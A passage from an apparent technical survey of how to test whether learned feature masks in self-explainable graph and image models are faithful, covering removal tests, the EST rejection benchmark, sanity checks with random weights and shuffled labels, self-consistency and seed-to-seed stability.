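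Keep-and-retrain tests are also vulnerable to encoding, which EVAL-X was designed to detect. On the colored graphs, a selector that keeps the violet node for "yes" and the green node for "no" would get a perfect score on KEAR, because the retrained model can learn to predict the answer from the color of the kept node.

### Gentler ways to remove a feature

Other researchers test the original model without retraining it and try to make the altered input less strange. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) introduces ROAD ("remove and debias"), which replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors plus a little noise. A plain gray patch reveals exactly which pixels an explanation selected, and its outline may reveal the class, which would distort the accuracy of a retrained model. ROAD hides most of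 this information by making the replaced pixels blend in with their surroundings.

ROAD fills in removed pixels from their neighbors, so it measures only the effect of losing detail that the neighbors don't supply. Cai and colleagues object that many explanation methods define importance relative to a particular baseline, such as a black image, so testing them with a different replacement changes the question. This objection also applies to gates trained with zeros. Averaging nearby pixels also has no obvious counterpart for molecules, because atom types such as carbon and oxygen can't be meaningfully averaged.

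*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) introduced scores that delete edges at random instead of all at once. In the setting that Azzolin and colleagues took from it, the sufficiency version, RFid−, deletes each edge outside the explanation with probability 0.9, and the necessity version, RFid+, deletes each edge inside it with probability 0.1. If an explanation has six edges, the necessity test leaves all six in place 53 percent of the time and deletes 0.6 edges on average. The graph therefore stays close to a normal one, but the score measures sensitivity to slight damage. A model for which any one of the six edges is enough would look as if it hardly needed the explanation. The sufficiency test changes the graph much more, because it deletes about nine tenths of the edges outside the explanation.

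*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) removes part of each word's representation, depending on the word's importance score. A language model represents a word as a long list of numbers. In the sufficiency test, a word with an importance of 0.8 keeps each of its numbers with probability 0.8, and the rest become zero. In the necessity test, it keeps each number with probability 0.2. These tests use the whole range of scores and need no cutoff, but they measure the model's reliance on partly erased words, not on the presence or absence of a word. Few models have been trained on partly erased words.

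Softened removal would need an adjustment for learned gates. If the prior keep probability is 0.7, a useless word's keep probability stays at 0.7. If the sufficiency test used these probabilities directly as importance scores, it would preserve 70 percent of every useless word, and almost any mask would look sufficient. Rescaling the gates so that 0.7 becomes zero would avoid this.

### Training a model to expect missing features

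Incomplete inputs should not be out of distribution for a model that has often trained on them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes such training in its definition of faithfulness. Under this definition, an explanation is faithful only relative to a stated set of input changes and a stated tolerance. The importance scores must predict the effects of those changes to within the tolerance, and the model must have trained on inputs changed in the same way. For masking, the model must have trained on masked text.

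A developer can work out from this definition what to do before anyone tests the model. The definition also limits the claim, since a model trained on text with single words missing meets the second condition for deleting single words but not for deleting whole sentences. Training on gaps may also change what a model relies on. If the −OH is removed from half of the training molecules that have one, learning the methyl as well can improve the model's predictions. The tests then describe that model correctly, but their results don't apply to an equally accurate model trained in the ordinary way.

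REAL-X, whose predictor trains on random masks, comes close to meeting the second condition, except for very small masks.

### Whether to run the selector again

A jointly trained model might seem to meet the condition too, because its predictor has only ever received gated inputs. But this makes one of the standard tests nearly worthless. Suppose the gates are all-or-nothing and the selector opens only the −OH gate. A tester who keeps the −OH, deletes the rest and sends the result straight to the predictor has repeated the original calculation. The prediction can't change, whatever the mask shows. A green or violet node would pass this test as easily as an −OH. (With GSAT the match is not exact, because gates at rest also let part of the input through.)

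The test is informative only if the tester runs the altered molecule through the whole model, starting with the selector, because any part of the selector's input may have affected the answer. Azzolin and colleagues do this by comparing g(e(G)) with g(e(G′)), where e is the selector, g is the predictor, G is the original graph and G′ is the altered one.

The two procedures can give opposite results in a necessity test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model gives 0.95 for "soluble" with only the −OH gate open, and the tester deletes the −OH. If the old gates stay in place, the predictor receives nothing useful and gives 0.50. If the selector runs again, it may open the methyl gate, and the predictor then gives 0.94. Both results are correct, because the predictor needed the −OH when it received nothing else, but the model as a whole did not need it.

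Claims about what the model relied on concern the whole model, both selector and predictor, so a tester should run the selector again after changing the input. Keeping the old gates is still useful for the narrower question of whether the predictor used everything it received. For example, if the selector opened the gates for both the −OH group and the ring, a tester can hold the gates fixed and delete the ring to find out whether the predictor ignored it.

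Running the selector again reintroduces distribution shift, this time in the selector. In ordinary joint training it is trained only on complete inputs, so it may choose strange gates for a molecule with most of its atoms missing. Recording the new gates along with the new prediction helps to locate such a failure, and the agreement between the first and second explanations can serve as a separate test.

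Necessity tests have a further problem with gated models. If the selector signals "no" by keeping the green node, deleting that node removes the signal, and the predictor can only guess. The prediction changes, so the green node counts as necessary. Azzolin and colleagues show that this node can also pass a sufficiency test. A graph with only the green node has no blue or red nodes, so blue nodes don't outnumber red ones and the model again predicts "no". Requiring both tests therefore doesn't reveal that the mask is misleading.

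### Masks that a test should reject

Researchers have usually checked these tests by comparing their scores with expected explanations or with masks that get progressively more random. Azzolin and colleagues built a harder check from masks that are certain to be unfaithful. They trained models to predict the label while opening only the gates of features chosen for being uninformative. These features were the green and violet nodes in the colored graphs, and pieces of the background in digit images divided into small patches (superpixels).

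After this training, GSAT classified 99.1 percent of the colored graphs and 93.8 percent of the digits correctly, close to its usual accuracy, and its gates followed the chosen pattern almost perfectly. No model could reach such accuracy from the marked features alone, so GSAT must have used something that the masks don't show.

The rejection ratio is the share of masks that a test identifies as unfaithful. For a sufficiency test, Azzolin and colleagues alter the graph outside the explanation up to 50 times, in the way the test allows. They reject the mask if any alteration changes the prediction or makes it highly uncertain, for example with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 when there are two classes. For a necessity test, they alter the explanation and reject the mask if any alteration leaves the prediction the same.

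They also proposed a test of their own, the Extension Sufficiency Test:

EST(E, G) = the largest value of d(f(G), f(G′)) over all graphs G′ that contain E and lie within G,

where f is the whole model, including the selector, and d measures how far two predictions differ. A value of zero means that no deletion outside the explanation affects the prediction. There are far too many such graphs to try them all, so the program samples them. It keeps each node outside the explanation with probability 0.5, then does the same for the remaining edges. Taking the largest change, and not the average, prevents many harmless deletions from hiding a harmful one.

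A test that rejected every mask would get a perfect rejection ratio. Azzolin and colleagues therefore trained other models to give masks that contain everything the task requires, such as all the blue nodes in a "yes" graph. A good test should reject very few of these. For GSAT, the percentages rejected were:

| Test | What it changes | Colored graphs, unfaithful | Colored graphs, sufficient | Digits, unfaithful | Digits, sufficient |
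|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | Deletes everything outside the mask | 12 | 1 | 65 | 1 |
| RFid− | Deletes most edges outside the mask | 11 | 0 | 99 | 15 |
| Suf | Swaps in the rest of another graph | 3 | 78 | 99 | 35 |
| CF | Randomizes the gate scores | 50 | 13 | 95 | 7 |
| EST | Deletes random nodes and edges outside the mask | 49 | 1 | 100 | 5 |

The results on the colored graphs depend on what each test can change. RFid− deletes edges, but the label depends only on the number of nodes of each color. Fid− leaves a single green or violet node, so a model that outputs "no" unless blue is ahead gives the same output as before for every "no" graph.

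On the colored graphs, Suf rejects only 3 percent of the bad masks but 78 percent of the good ones, because it takes the replacement parts from another graph with the same label. If the mask marks only the violet node, the replacement contains all the red and blue nodes of another "yes" graph. Blue nodes outnumber red ones there too, so the prediction holds and Suf accepts the bad mask. In a graph with five blue nodes and three red ones, a mask on the five blue nodes is sufficient. But if the other graph has 40 blue nodes and 30 red ones, and its own mask covers the blue nodes, Suf transfers only the 30 red ones. Red nodes then outnumber blue ones 30 to five, the prediction changes, and Suf rejects the sufficient mask.

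On the digits, most tests do well because a digit depends on how its patches fit together, and large changes to the unmarked part destroy it. But some of Suf's 99 percent probably comes from distribution shift. The replacement shows the same digit, so the prediction could have stayed the same, but Suf attaches the marked patches to it at random. Suf also rejected 35 percent of the sufficient masks, which suggests that the combined graphs make the model's predictions unreliable. EST rejected only 5 percent of those masks, so its 100 percent is more credible.

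EST still misses about half of the unfaithful masks on the colored graphs. A rough calculation for a model that counts perfectly suggests why. With 50 blue nodes and 40 red ones, keeping each node with probability 0.5 leaves at least as many red nodes as blue in about 17 percent of samples, so 50 samples almost certainly include such a case. With 60 blue and 30 red, this happens in about 0.1 percent of samples, and 50 samples include a case only about 5 percent of the time. The mask is equally bad in both settings, but EST usually detects it only when the two counts are close. Azzolin and colleagues found that EST's rejection ratio for GSAT rose to about 65 percent with more samples, while the other tests' ratios stayed flat or leveled off at about 17 percent.

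The comparison gives EST some advantages. Fid− tests only one alteration, while EST tests 50 and so has more chances to find a change. The number of samples affects the ratio, so ratios from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same number. Every unfaithful mask in the benchmark also leaves out something important, which is the kind of error EST is meant to detect.

EST can't detect a mask that includes too much. When GSAT marked every word of a tweet, EST never rejected the mask, because there were no words outside it to delete. EST also doesn't test whether the marked features are necessary, so a mask on one of three interchangeable −OH groups passes.

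EST can also give false alarms, since a sampled graph may change the prediction only because it is unusual. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they would rather reject a faithful mask than approve a deceptive one, but the risk makes some results hard to interpret. EST rejected 64.5 percent of the masks from ordinary GSAT models on Mutag, which could mean that the masks omit atoms the model used, or that the model can't handle molecules with half their atoms missing. On the colored graphs, where the rule is known, EST rejected 59 percent of GSAT's ordinary masks, compared with 12 percent for Fid− and 6 percent for RFid−.

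Azzolin and colleagues also tested masks that look right but don't reflect the model. They colored two patches of each digit image to match its label, then trained GSAT to mark only the digit and its immediate surroundings. The model still relied on the patches, since swapping their colors for those of another digit cut accuracy from almost 100 percent to 3.4 percent. EST rejected 54 percent of the masks, Fid− 45 percent and RFid− 16 percent, so even the best of the three tests accepted nearly half.

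## Running checks whose right answer is known in advance

In the test with colored digit patches, the researchers knew what the model relied on because they had planted it. Other checks also set the right answer in advance, either by building it into the data or by destroying whatever the model could have learned.

### Data with known relevant features

Miao and colleagues built four scientific datasets to test LRI. In ActsTrack, the relevant points are the detector hits left by two muons. Tau3Mu is similar, but the label depends on whether a tau particle decayed into three muons. In SynMol, a molecule is positive if it contains two particular groups of atoms, and the atoms in those groups are the relevant points. In PLBind, the label indicates whether a drug-like molecule binds strongly to a protein, and the relevant points are the amino acids in the binding site.

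Miao and colleagues didn't train the models on these answers, and they tuned both LRI and the competing methods only by prediction performance. The table gives the ranking score AUC, for which guessing gives 50 percent, for one network, DGCNN.

| Dataset | Relevant points, average | LRI-Gaussian | LRI-Bernoulli | Best post-hoc method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActsTrack | 23 of 109 | 95.5 | 90.3 | 88.2 |
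| Tau3Mu | 5.5 of 17 | 81.4 | 77.9 | 80.8 |
| SynMol | 6.6 of 22 | 99.0 | 96.0 | 82.0 |
| PLBind | 132 of 340 | 51.8 | 55.5 | 53.8 |

The best post-hoc method on ActsTrack was a version of PGExplainer adapted to points. On Tau3Mu, a simple gradient method came within 0.6 of LRI-Gaussian, which is about as much as scores vary between runs. On PLBind, every method scored between 48 and 60 with all three networks, although the top of LRI-Bernoulli's ranking was clearly better than chance. The networks themselves predicted binding fairly well, with AUCs of 80 to 88. A low score could therefore mean that the masks are poor or that the binding site is a poor standard for judging them.

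Some scores were far below 50. With the Point Transformer network, an adapted GNNExplainer scored 25 on SynMol and 30 on Tau3Mu, with little variation between runs. It had separated the relevant points from the rest but ranked them at the bottom of the list. A user who didn't know the right answers would have looked at the top of the list and taken the wrong points as relevant.

Miao and colleagues tested GSAT on eight datasets, six of which have expected edges. These are its average AUCs over ten seeds:

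| Dataset | GSAT with GIN | GSAT with PNA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ba-2Motif | 98.7 | 93.8 | 92.5 (GraphMask) |
| Mutag | 99.6 | 99.1 | 91.0 (IB-subgraph) |
| Digit images | 83.4 | 84.7 | 73.1 (GraphMask) |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.5 | 78.5 | 83.3 | 78.2 (DIR) |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.7 | 74.1 | 86.9 | 77.7 (DIR) |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 | 72.0 | 88.7 | 72.3 (PGExplainer) |

GSAT did clearly better than the alternatives on the first three datasets. On Spurious-Motif, where the base of the graph misleadingly matches the label during training, GSAT with GIN was no better than the best alternative. GSAT did better only with PNA, a more expressive network, while the other methods in the table used GIN. The remaining two datasets, movie-review sentences and molecules tested against HIV, have no expected edges, so their results show only that GSAT with GIN predicted about as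 well as GIN alone.

### A match with the data is not proof of use

A high score shows that a mask marks features that are relevant in the data. But as Rathee, Anand and colleagues point out in *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph networks, researchers who plant a pattern in synthetic graphs can't always be sure that the model used it.

GSAT's results contain a likely example. When training started from a pretrained GIN network with b = 0.9, the mask's AUC was 83.6, so the planted pattern's edges usually ranked above the others. But the model classified only 39.7 percent of test graphs correctly, and guessing among three classes would get about 33 percent right. The pattern determines the label, so a predictor that made good use of the marked edges would have done much better. The predictor may have been unable to tell the patterns apart, or it may have kept relying on the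 base, which was still available because with r = 0.7 even an irrelevant edge gets through most of the time.

The comparison can also count a faithful mask on the methyl as an error if the answer key lists only the −OH. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) calls this the redundant evidence pitfall and credits Faber and colleagues with identifying it.

Rathee and colleagues propose a check that gives better evidence of what the model uses. They take nodes that a graph network classifies wrongly and connect each one to training nodes that have its correct label. They call these added edges decoys. They then retrain the model on the altered graph and keep only the nodes that it now classifies correctly, because a change from wrong to right suggests that the model used the decoys. For these nodes, they measure how many of the decoys the explanation includes and how much of the explanation consists of decoys.

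Retraining alone can also change a prediction, so a careful tester would first retrain without decoys and exclude any node that the new model predicts correctly anyway. For gates, the tester could add a marker to some molecules, confirm that removing it changes the jointly trained model's predictions, and then check whether the marker's gate is open. Without the removal step, the tester wouldn't know whether the model uses the marker.

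### Random weights and shuffled labels

Known answers are rare outside synthetic data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two checks that don't need a known answer. Each destroys something an explanation should depend on, then tests whether the explanation changes.

The first check replaces a trained model's weights with random ones. The tester can randomize the layers one after another, starting from the output, or randomize only one layer. After each step, the tester explains the same image again and compares the result with the original explanation. An explanation that barely changes can't help debug the model, since it would look nearly the same if the model had learned nothing.

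The second check shuffles the training labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on the shuffled labels until they exceeded 95 percent accuracy on the training examples. The labels no longer had any connection with the images, so the networks had to memorize them, and accuracy on test images was no better than guessing. If the explanations for a network trained on shuffled labels resemble those for a network trained on the real labels, they don't reflect the relationship between images and labels.

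Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes in an image without using a model.

For other methods, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. With integrated gradients, they could still recognize the bird in one picture after randomizing several blocks of the network. The rank correlation between the original and new maps also stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers, a change they would have missed by looking only at the picture.

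### The dispute over these checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a sound method fail the check. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object. A random network may respond to it, as a trained one does, and the correct maps for both networks would then highlight the digit. The maps would be similar because of the task, not because of a fault in the method.

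They express this in the language of causal inference. The task affects both which model results from training and which images the tester uses, so it confounds the comparison. Their remedy is to average over several tasks t:

effect of the model on image x = Σ P(t | x) [ S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′) ],

where S is the map, M_t is the model trained on task t, and M′ is the random one. The original check uses only ordinary tasks, such as naming the digit.

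In one of Yona and Greenfeld's new tasks, half of the digits were missing their lower half, and the model had to detect the damage. In another, some images contained a digit and a rectangle or circle, and they trained one model to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. They also paired photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only one of the two determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation, like plain gradients, gave different maps for trained and random models. The maps also highlighted the object relevant to the task.

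These experiments show that guided backpropagation depends at least partly on the model. But someone who uses it to explain ordinary digit classifiers still can't tell a trained network from a random one by the maps. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that if both methods pass on a well-chosen task, the check may be too weak to distinguish between them.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) criticizes the version that starts from the output. That version calls for caution because, while only the top layers are random, the lower ones still detect what they learned to detect, and a strong signal from them is likely to affect even a random output. Some similarity between the maps from before and after randomization is therefore correct, but nobody knows how much to expect.

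Researchers still use these checks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomizes the weights of HiT, an image model designed to be interpretable, and reports that its maps change a great deal. The paper concludes from this that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test doesn't establish that, because a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong regions.

In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) measures an effect on decisions instead of the similarity of two maps. The models plan delivery routes one stop at a time. Afifi disturbs the input that an explanation ranks highest, records how often the model's next choice changes, and divides this rate by the same rate for a copy with random weights. A ratio near 1 means the explanation works no better on the trained model than on the random copy. But the ratio also depends on how stable the random copy's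 choices are. If its options are nearly tied, any disturbance can change its choice, so even a good explanation of the trained model may get a low ratio.

### Adapting the checks to gates

Both checks need changes before they can test learned gates. The outcomes below are predictions from the training objective, not results of published experiments.

In a jointly trained model, the selector produces the mask. Miao and colleagues note that LRI's selector and predictor can have separate encoders. Randomizing the predictor then leaves every gate unchanged, so the model fails the check even if its masks are faithful. GSAT's two networks share everything except their last layers, so randomizing the shared part scrambles the gates, and GSAT passes even if its masks are unfaithful. The architecture alone determines both results, so neither is evidence of whether the masks are faithful.

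The tester therefore has to refit the gates by freezing a predictor with random weights and training a new selector for it with the same penalty. The expected result depends on the target. In post-hoc gating, the target is the frozen model's own output, and a random model still responds to some features more than others, so the new mask should differ from the original but needn't be uniform. On data like the digit images, the two masks may even be legitimately similar, as Yona and Greenfeld pointed out.

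If the target is the true label, the selector can learn masks that push the random predictor towards the right answer. Suppose the random predictor gives a higher probability of "soluble" whenever it receives a ring. The selector can then open the ring's gate for soluble molecules and close it for insoluble ones. High accuracy in this test would be a warning about encoding, because the frozen random predictor has learned nothing about solubility and all the information about it must have come from the selector.

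Shuffling the labels is easier to adapt because both networks can train from scratch. No feature predicts a shuffled label on held-out molecules, so closing a gate doesn't make predictions on them worse. With a KL penalty, the gates on these molecules should then settle near r. An STG gate should close, because its penalty increases with the number of open gates, and LRI-Gaussian's noise should return to its reference level.

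Memorization can make this prediction fail. A selector that learns to open gates for rare atoms, because they help identify individual training molecules, will also open them for rare atoms in new molecules. By the formula for one gate, a feature that lowers the training loss by only 0.04 gets a keep probability of 0.86 when r = 0.7 and β = 0.04, GSAT's value for a graph of 25 edges. Held-out gates well above r in a shuffled run therefore show how much overfitting alone can raise a score.

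GSAT lowers r during training, which also affects this check. When the labels are random, the pass with the best validation performance may be an early one, because further training only adds memorization. The gates should then be near 0.9, so comparing them with r's final value of 0.7 would make every feature look relevant.

One shuffled run gives a single reference value, but several runs allow a statistical test. A tester could train 19 models on differently shuffled labels and, for each model, average the highest gate score in each held-out molecule. If the real labels had no connection with the molecules, the model trained on them would have the highest of the 20 averages only one time in 20. An average higher than all 19 is evidence that the gates respond to something real in the data. This result doesn't show which gates are right, and a selector that encodes the real labels in carbon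 and hydrogen atoms would also pass.

### Adding features that cannot matter

Shuffling the labels makes every feature irrelevant. A tester can also keep the labels and add features that are irrelevant by construction. In a table, the simplest way is to copy an existing column and shuffle its values between rows. The copy has the same range and distribution as the original but no relation to the label. The copy's gate should settle near r, or near zero under a count penalty.

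The copies also give the user a threshold. Suppose r = 0.5 and the highest average keep probability among 100 shuffled copies is 0.58. A real column at 0.56 is above r, but this is not evidence that the column matters. This threshold is more useful than the theoretical resting value because it includes the effects of imperfect training and chance patterns, which can be strong in small datasets. With 100 rows and 500 random columns, the column that best matches the label typically has a correlation of about 0.3 with it.

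Some published tests already include features known to be irrelevant, such as the 480 in STG's synthetic data and the unused columns in the Syn datasets. Those datasets are entirely synthetic, but shuffled copies of features can also be added to real data, even when nobody knows which of the original features are relevant.

Graphs are harder, because an added atom changes the molecule's structure. The tester could give each atom an extra random number as a feature, but a gate that blocks whole atoms can't block that number separately. The tester could also add an unconnected node, but a model may use it to signal the label, as some models did with the green and violet nodes in the colored graphs.

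An open gate on an irrelevant feature can therefore have two causes. If the gate opens about equally often in both classes, the model has probably overfitted. If it opens for one class and stays closed for the other, the selector is probably encoding the label. Closed gates on all the added features are weaker evidence, because the selector may instead encode the label with an original carbon atom.

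### Explaining the explanation

Testers can also check whether a self-explainable model is self-consistent. They run it on a graph, multiply each edge by the score the model gave it, and run the model again on the result. If the first scores kept what the model needed, the second run should mark the same edges. The usual measure is the average absolute difference between the two sets of scores.

Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, connect this property to faithfulness and train models to have it. They also find that existing models are inconsistent. On data with expected explanations, the scores differed mainly on edges outside the expected pattern and changed little on edges within it.

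*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause of this inconsistency. A graph network computes an edge's score from the representations of its two end nodes, which include messages from neighboring nodes. Weakening some edges changes these messages, so the scores can change even though the model's weights stay the same.

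This doesn't explain why only some edges change. The paper hypothesizes that the model has learned to classify some edges as important and others as unimportant from the edges' own features, so these edges keep their scores when their surroundings change. The model hasn't learned to classify the remaining edges this way, so their scores depend mostly on the neighborhood.

To test the hypothesis, Tai and colleagues measured how much each edge's score and its neighbors' scores changed between the two runs. They used SMGNN, which penalizes the size of its mask, on the BA-2Motifs graphs. With a weak penalty, the two changes were more closely correlated for edges outside the pattern than for edges in it. As the penalty grew, the correlation for edges in the pattern rose, and at the strongest setting it could exceed the correlation for edges outside the pattern. Accuracy at that setting fell to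 81 percent, from between 95 and 97 percent. Tai and colleagues conclude that a very strict limit on the mask prevents the model from reliably marking even the important edges.

The correlations fit this account but don't establish it. Neighboring edges affect each other's scores, and their scores may also change together because of something the edges share, such as a node with many connections. GSAT's penalty also pulls edges towards r instead of limiting the total, so the limited-budget argument applies to it less directly.

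The proposed remedy, self-denoising, lowers the scores of unstable edges:

new score = max(0, (1 − η |m₁ − m₂|) m₁),

where m₁ and m₂ are the edge's scores in the first and second run, and η sets the strength. Take an edge that goes from 0.85 to 0.55 and another that goes from 0.80 to 0.78. With η = 1, their new scores are 0.60 and 0.78, which reverses their order. Any η above about 0.21 would do so.

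Tai and colleagues applied this to four types of model on four datasets, and the AUC against the expected edges rose in all 16 cases, by up to 3.9 points. For GSAT, the AUC rose from 90.7 to 92.2 on the Benzene data and from 99.0 to 99.1 on Mutagenicity, where there was little room to improve. The second run added only 4 to 6 percent to the computing time.

The results for faithfulness were mixed. On Benzene, GSAT's Fid− score, where lower is better, improved from 1.8 to 1.1 percent. On Mutagenicity it stayed at 1.1, and for GAT, an attention-based model, it worsened from 0.4 to 1.2. Tai and colleagues suspect that distribution shift and redundant edges affect these scores. Self-denoising clearly brings masks closer to what people expect, but it is less clear that the masks better reflect what the model used. It also makes the gates harder to interpret, because an irrelevant edge that rested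 at r = 0.7 may end up anywhere below 0.7.

### How a consistent mask can be unfaithful

A selector that opens the ring's gate in every molecule gives the same mask twice. If the predictor gets its information from gates at rest, the mask is consistent but misses what the prediction depends on.

For a less trivial case, suppose the selector for the colored graphs signals "no" by keeping the green node and "yes" by keeping the violet one. As in the sufficiency test, a "no" graph cut down to its green node still counts as "no", so the selector keeps green again and the check misses the problem. The check catches the problem in a "yes" graph, because blue has no lead when only the violet node remains, so the selector no longer keeps that node.

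But the check described above multiplies by the scores instead of deleting. If the other gates all have the same value, red and blue keep their proportions. Blue is still ahead, so the selector marks violet again, and the bad mask now passes for both classes. To detect this kind of failure, a tester should therefore also use all-or-nothing masks, although these give the selector inputs that are less like its training data.

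A faithful first mask can also fail the check, because distribution shift in the selector can change the second mask. Passing is weaker evidence of faithfulness if the model was trained for self-consistency, because that training directly rewarded agreement between the masks.

### Training again with other seeds

Repeating the whole training with a new random seed tests whether a mask can be reproduced. On Ba-2Motif with GIN, GSAT's AUC had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points over ten seeds, compared with 8.1 for GraphMask and 28.4 for IB-subgraph. But equal AUCs don't imply equal masks, since two unrelated random rankings both score about 50.

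The check has to compare the masks themselves, and compare their overlap with the overlap expected by chance. Two runs that each pick 12 of the 109 hits in an ActsTrack collision at random share 1.3 hits on average. Afifi directly compares the explanations of models trained with different seeds, checking how often they rank the same stop first and how much their top three stops overlap.

Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that self-explainable graph models trained with different seeds give inconsistent explanations. They attribute this to redundancy. In their account, the penalty on explanation size is too weak, so masks include edges that the prediction doesn't need, and these extra edges differ from run to run. The penalty is weak partly because developers choose it by validation accuracy, which may hardly fall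 when a mask contains extra edges.

A stronger penalty isn't a complete answer, because it also favors the smallest possible mask, including one on an uninformative node.

Tai and colleagues instead combine the explanations of several models, which reduces the effect of redundancy. Using five models takes about five times as much computation. Applying self-denoising first improved the results further, so the two methods seem to remove different errors. The combined mask is useful for learning about the data but harder to justify as an explanation of one deployed model, because the other four may have relied on different features.

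When masks differ between seeds, each may still be correct, since the models may rely on different features. Refitting the gates to one frozen predictor, as De Cao and colleagues did with DiffMask, distinguishes this from unstable fitting. If the masks still vary, either the fitting is unstable or the predictor can use several features interchangeably.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. The runs share the same data, architecture and penalty, so they can all be wrong in the same way. As the calculation for duplicated features showed, every run can also give two features moderate scores when the information they share is decisive.

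The number of runs limits how precisely the variation can be measured. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) repeats its method with three seeds on 20 graphs per dataset and warns that the standard deviation gives only an order of magnitude. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation estimated from three runs falls between 0.16 and 1.9 times the true value in 95 percent of cases. With ten runs, the range narrows to between 0.55 and 1.45 times, which is still too wide to rank two methods with similar stability.
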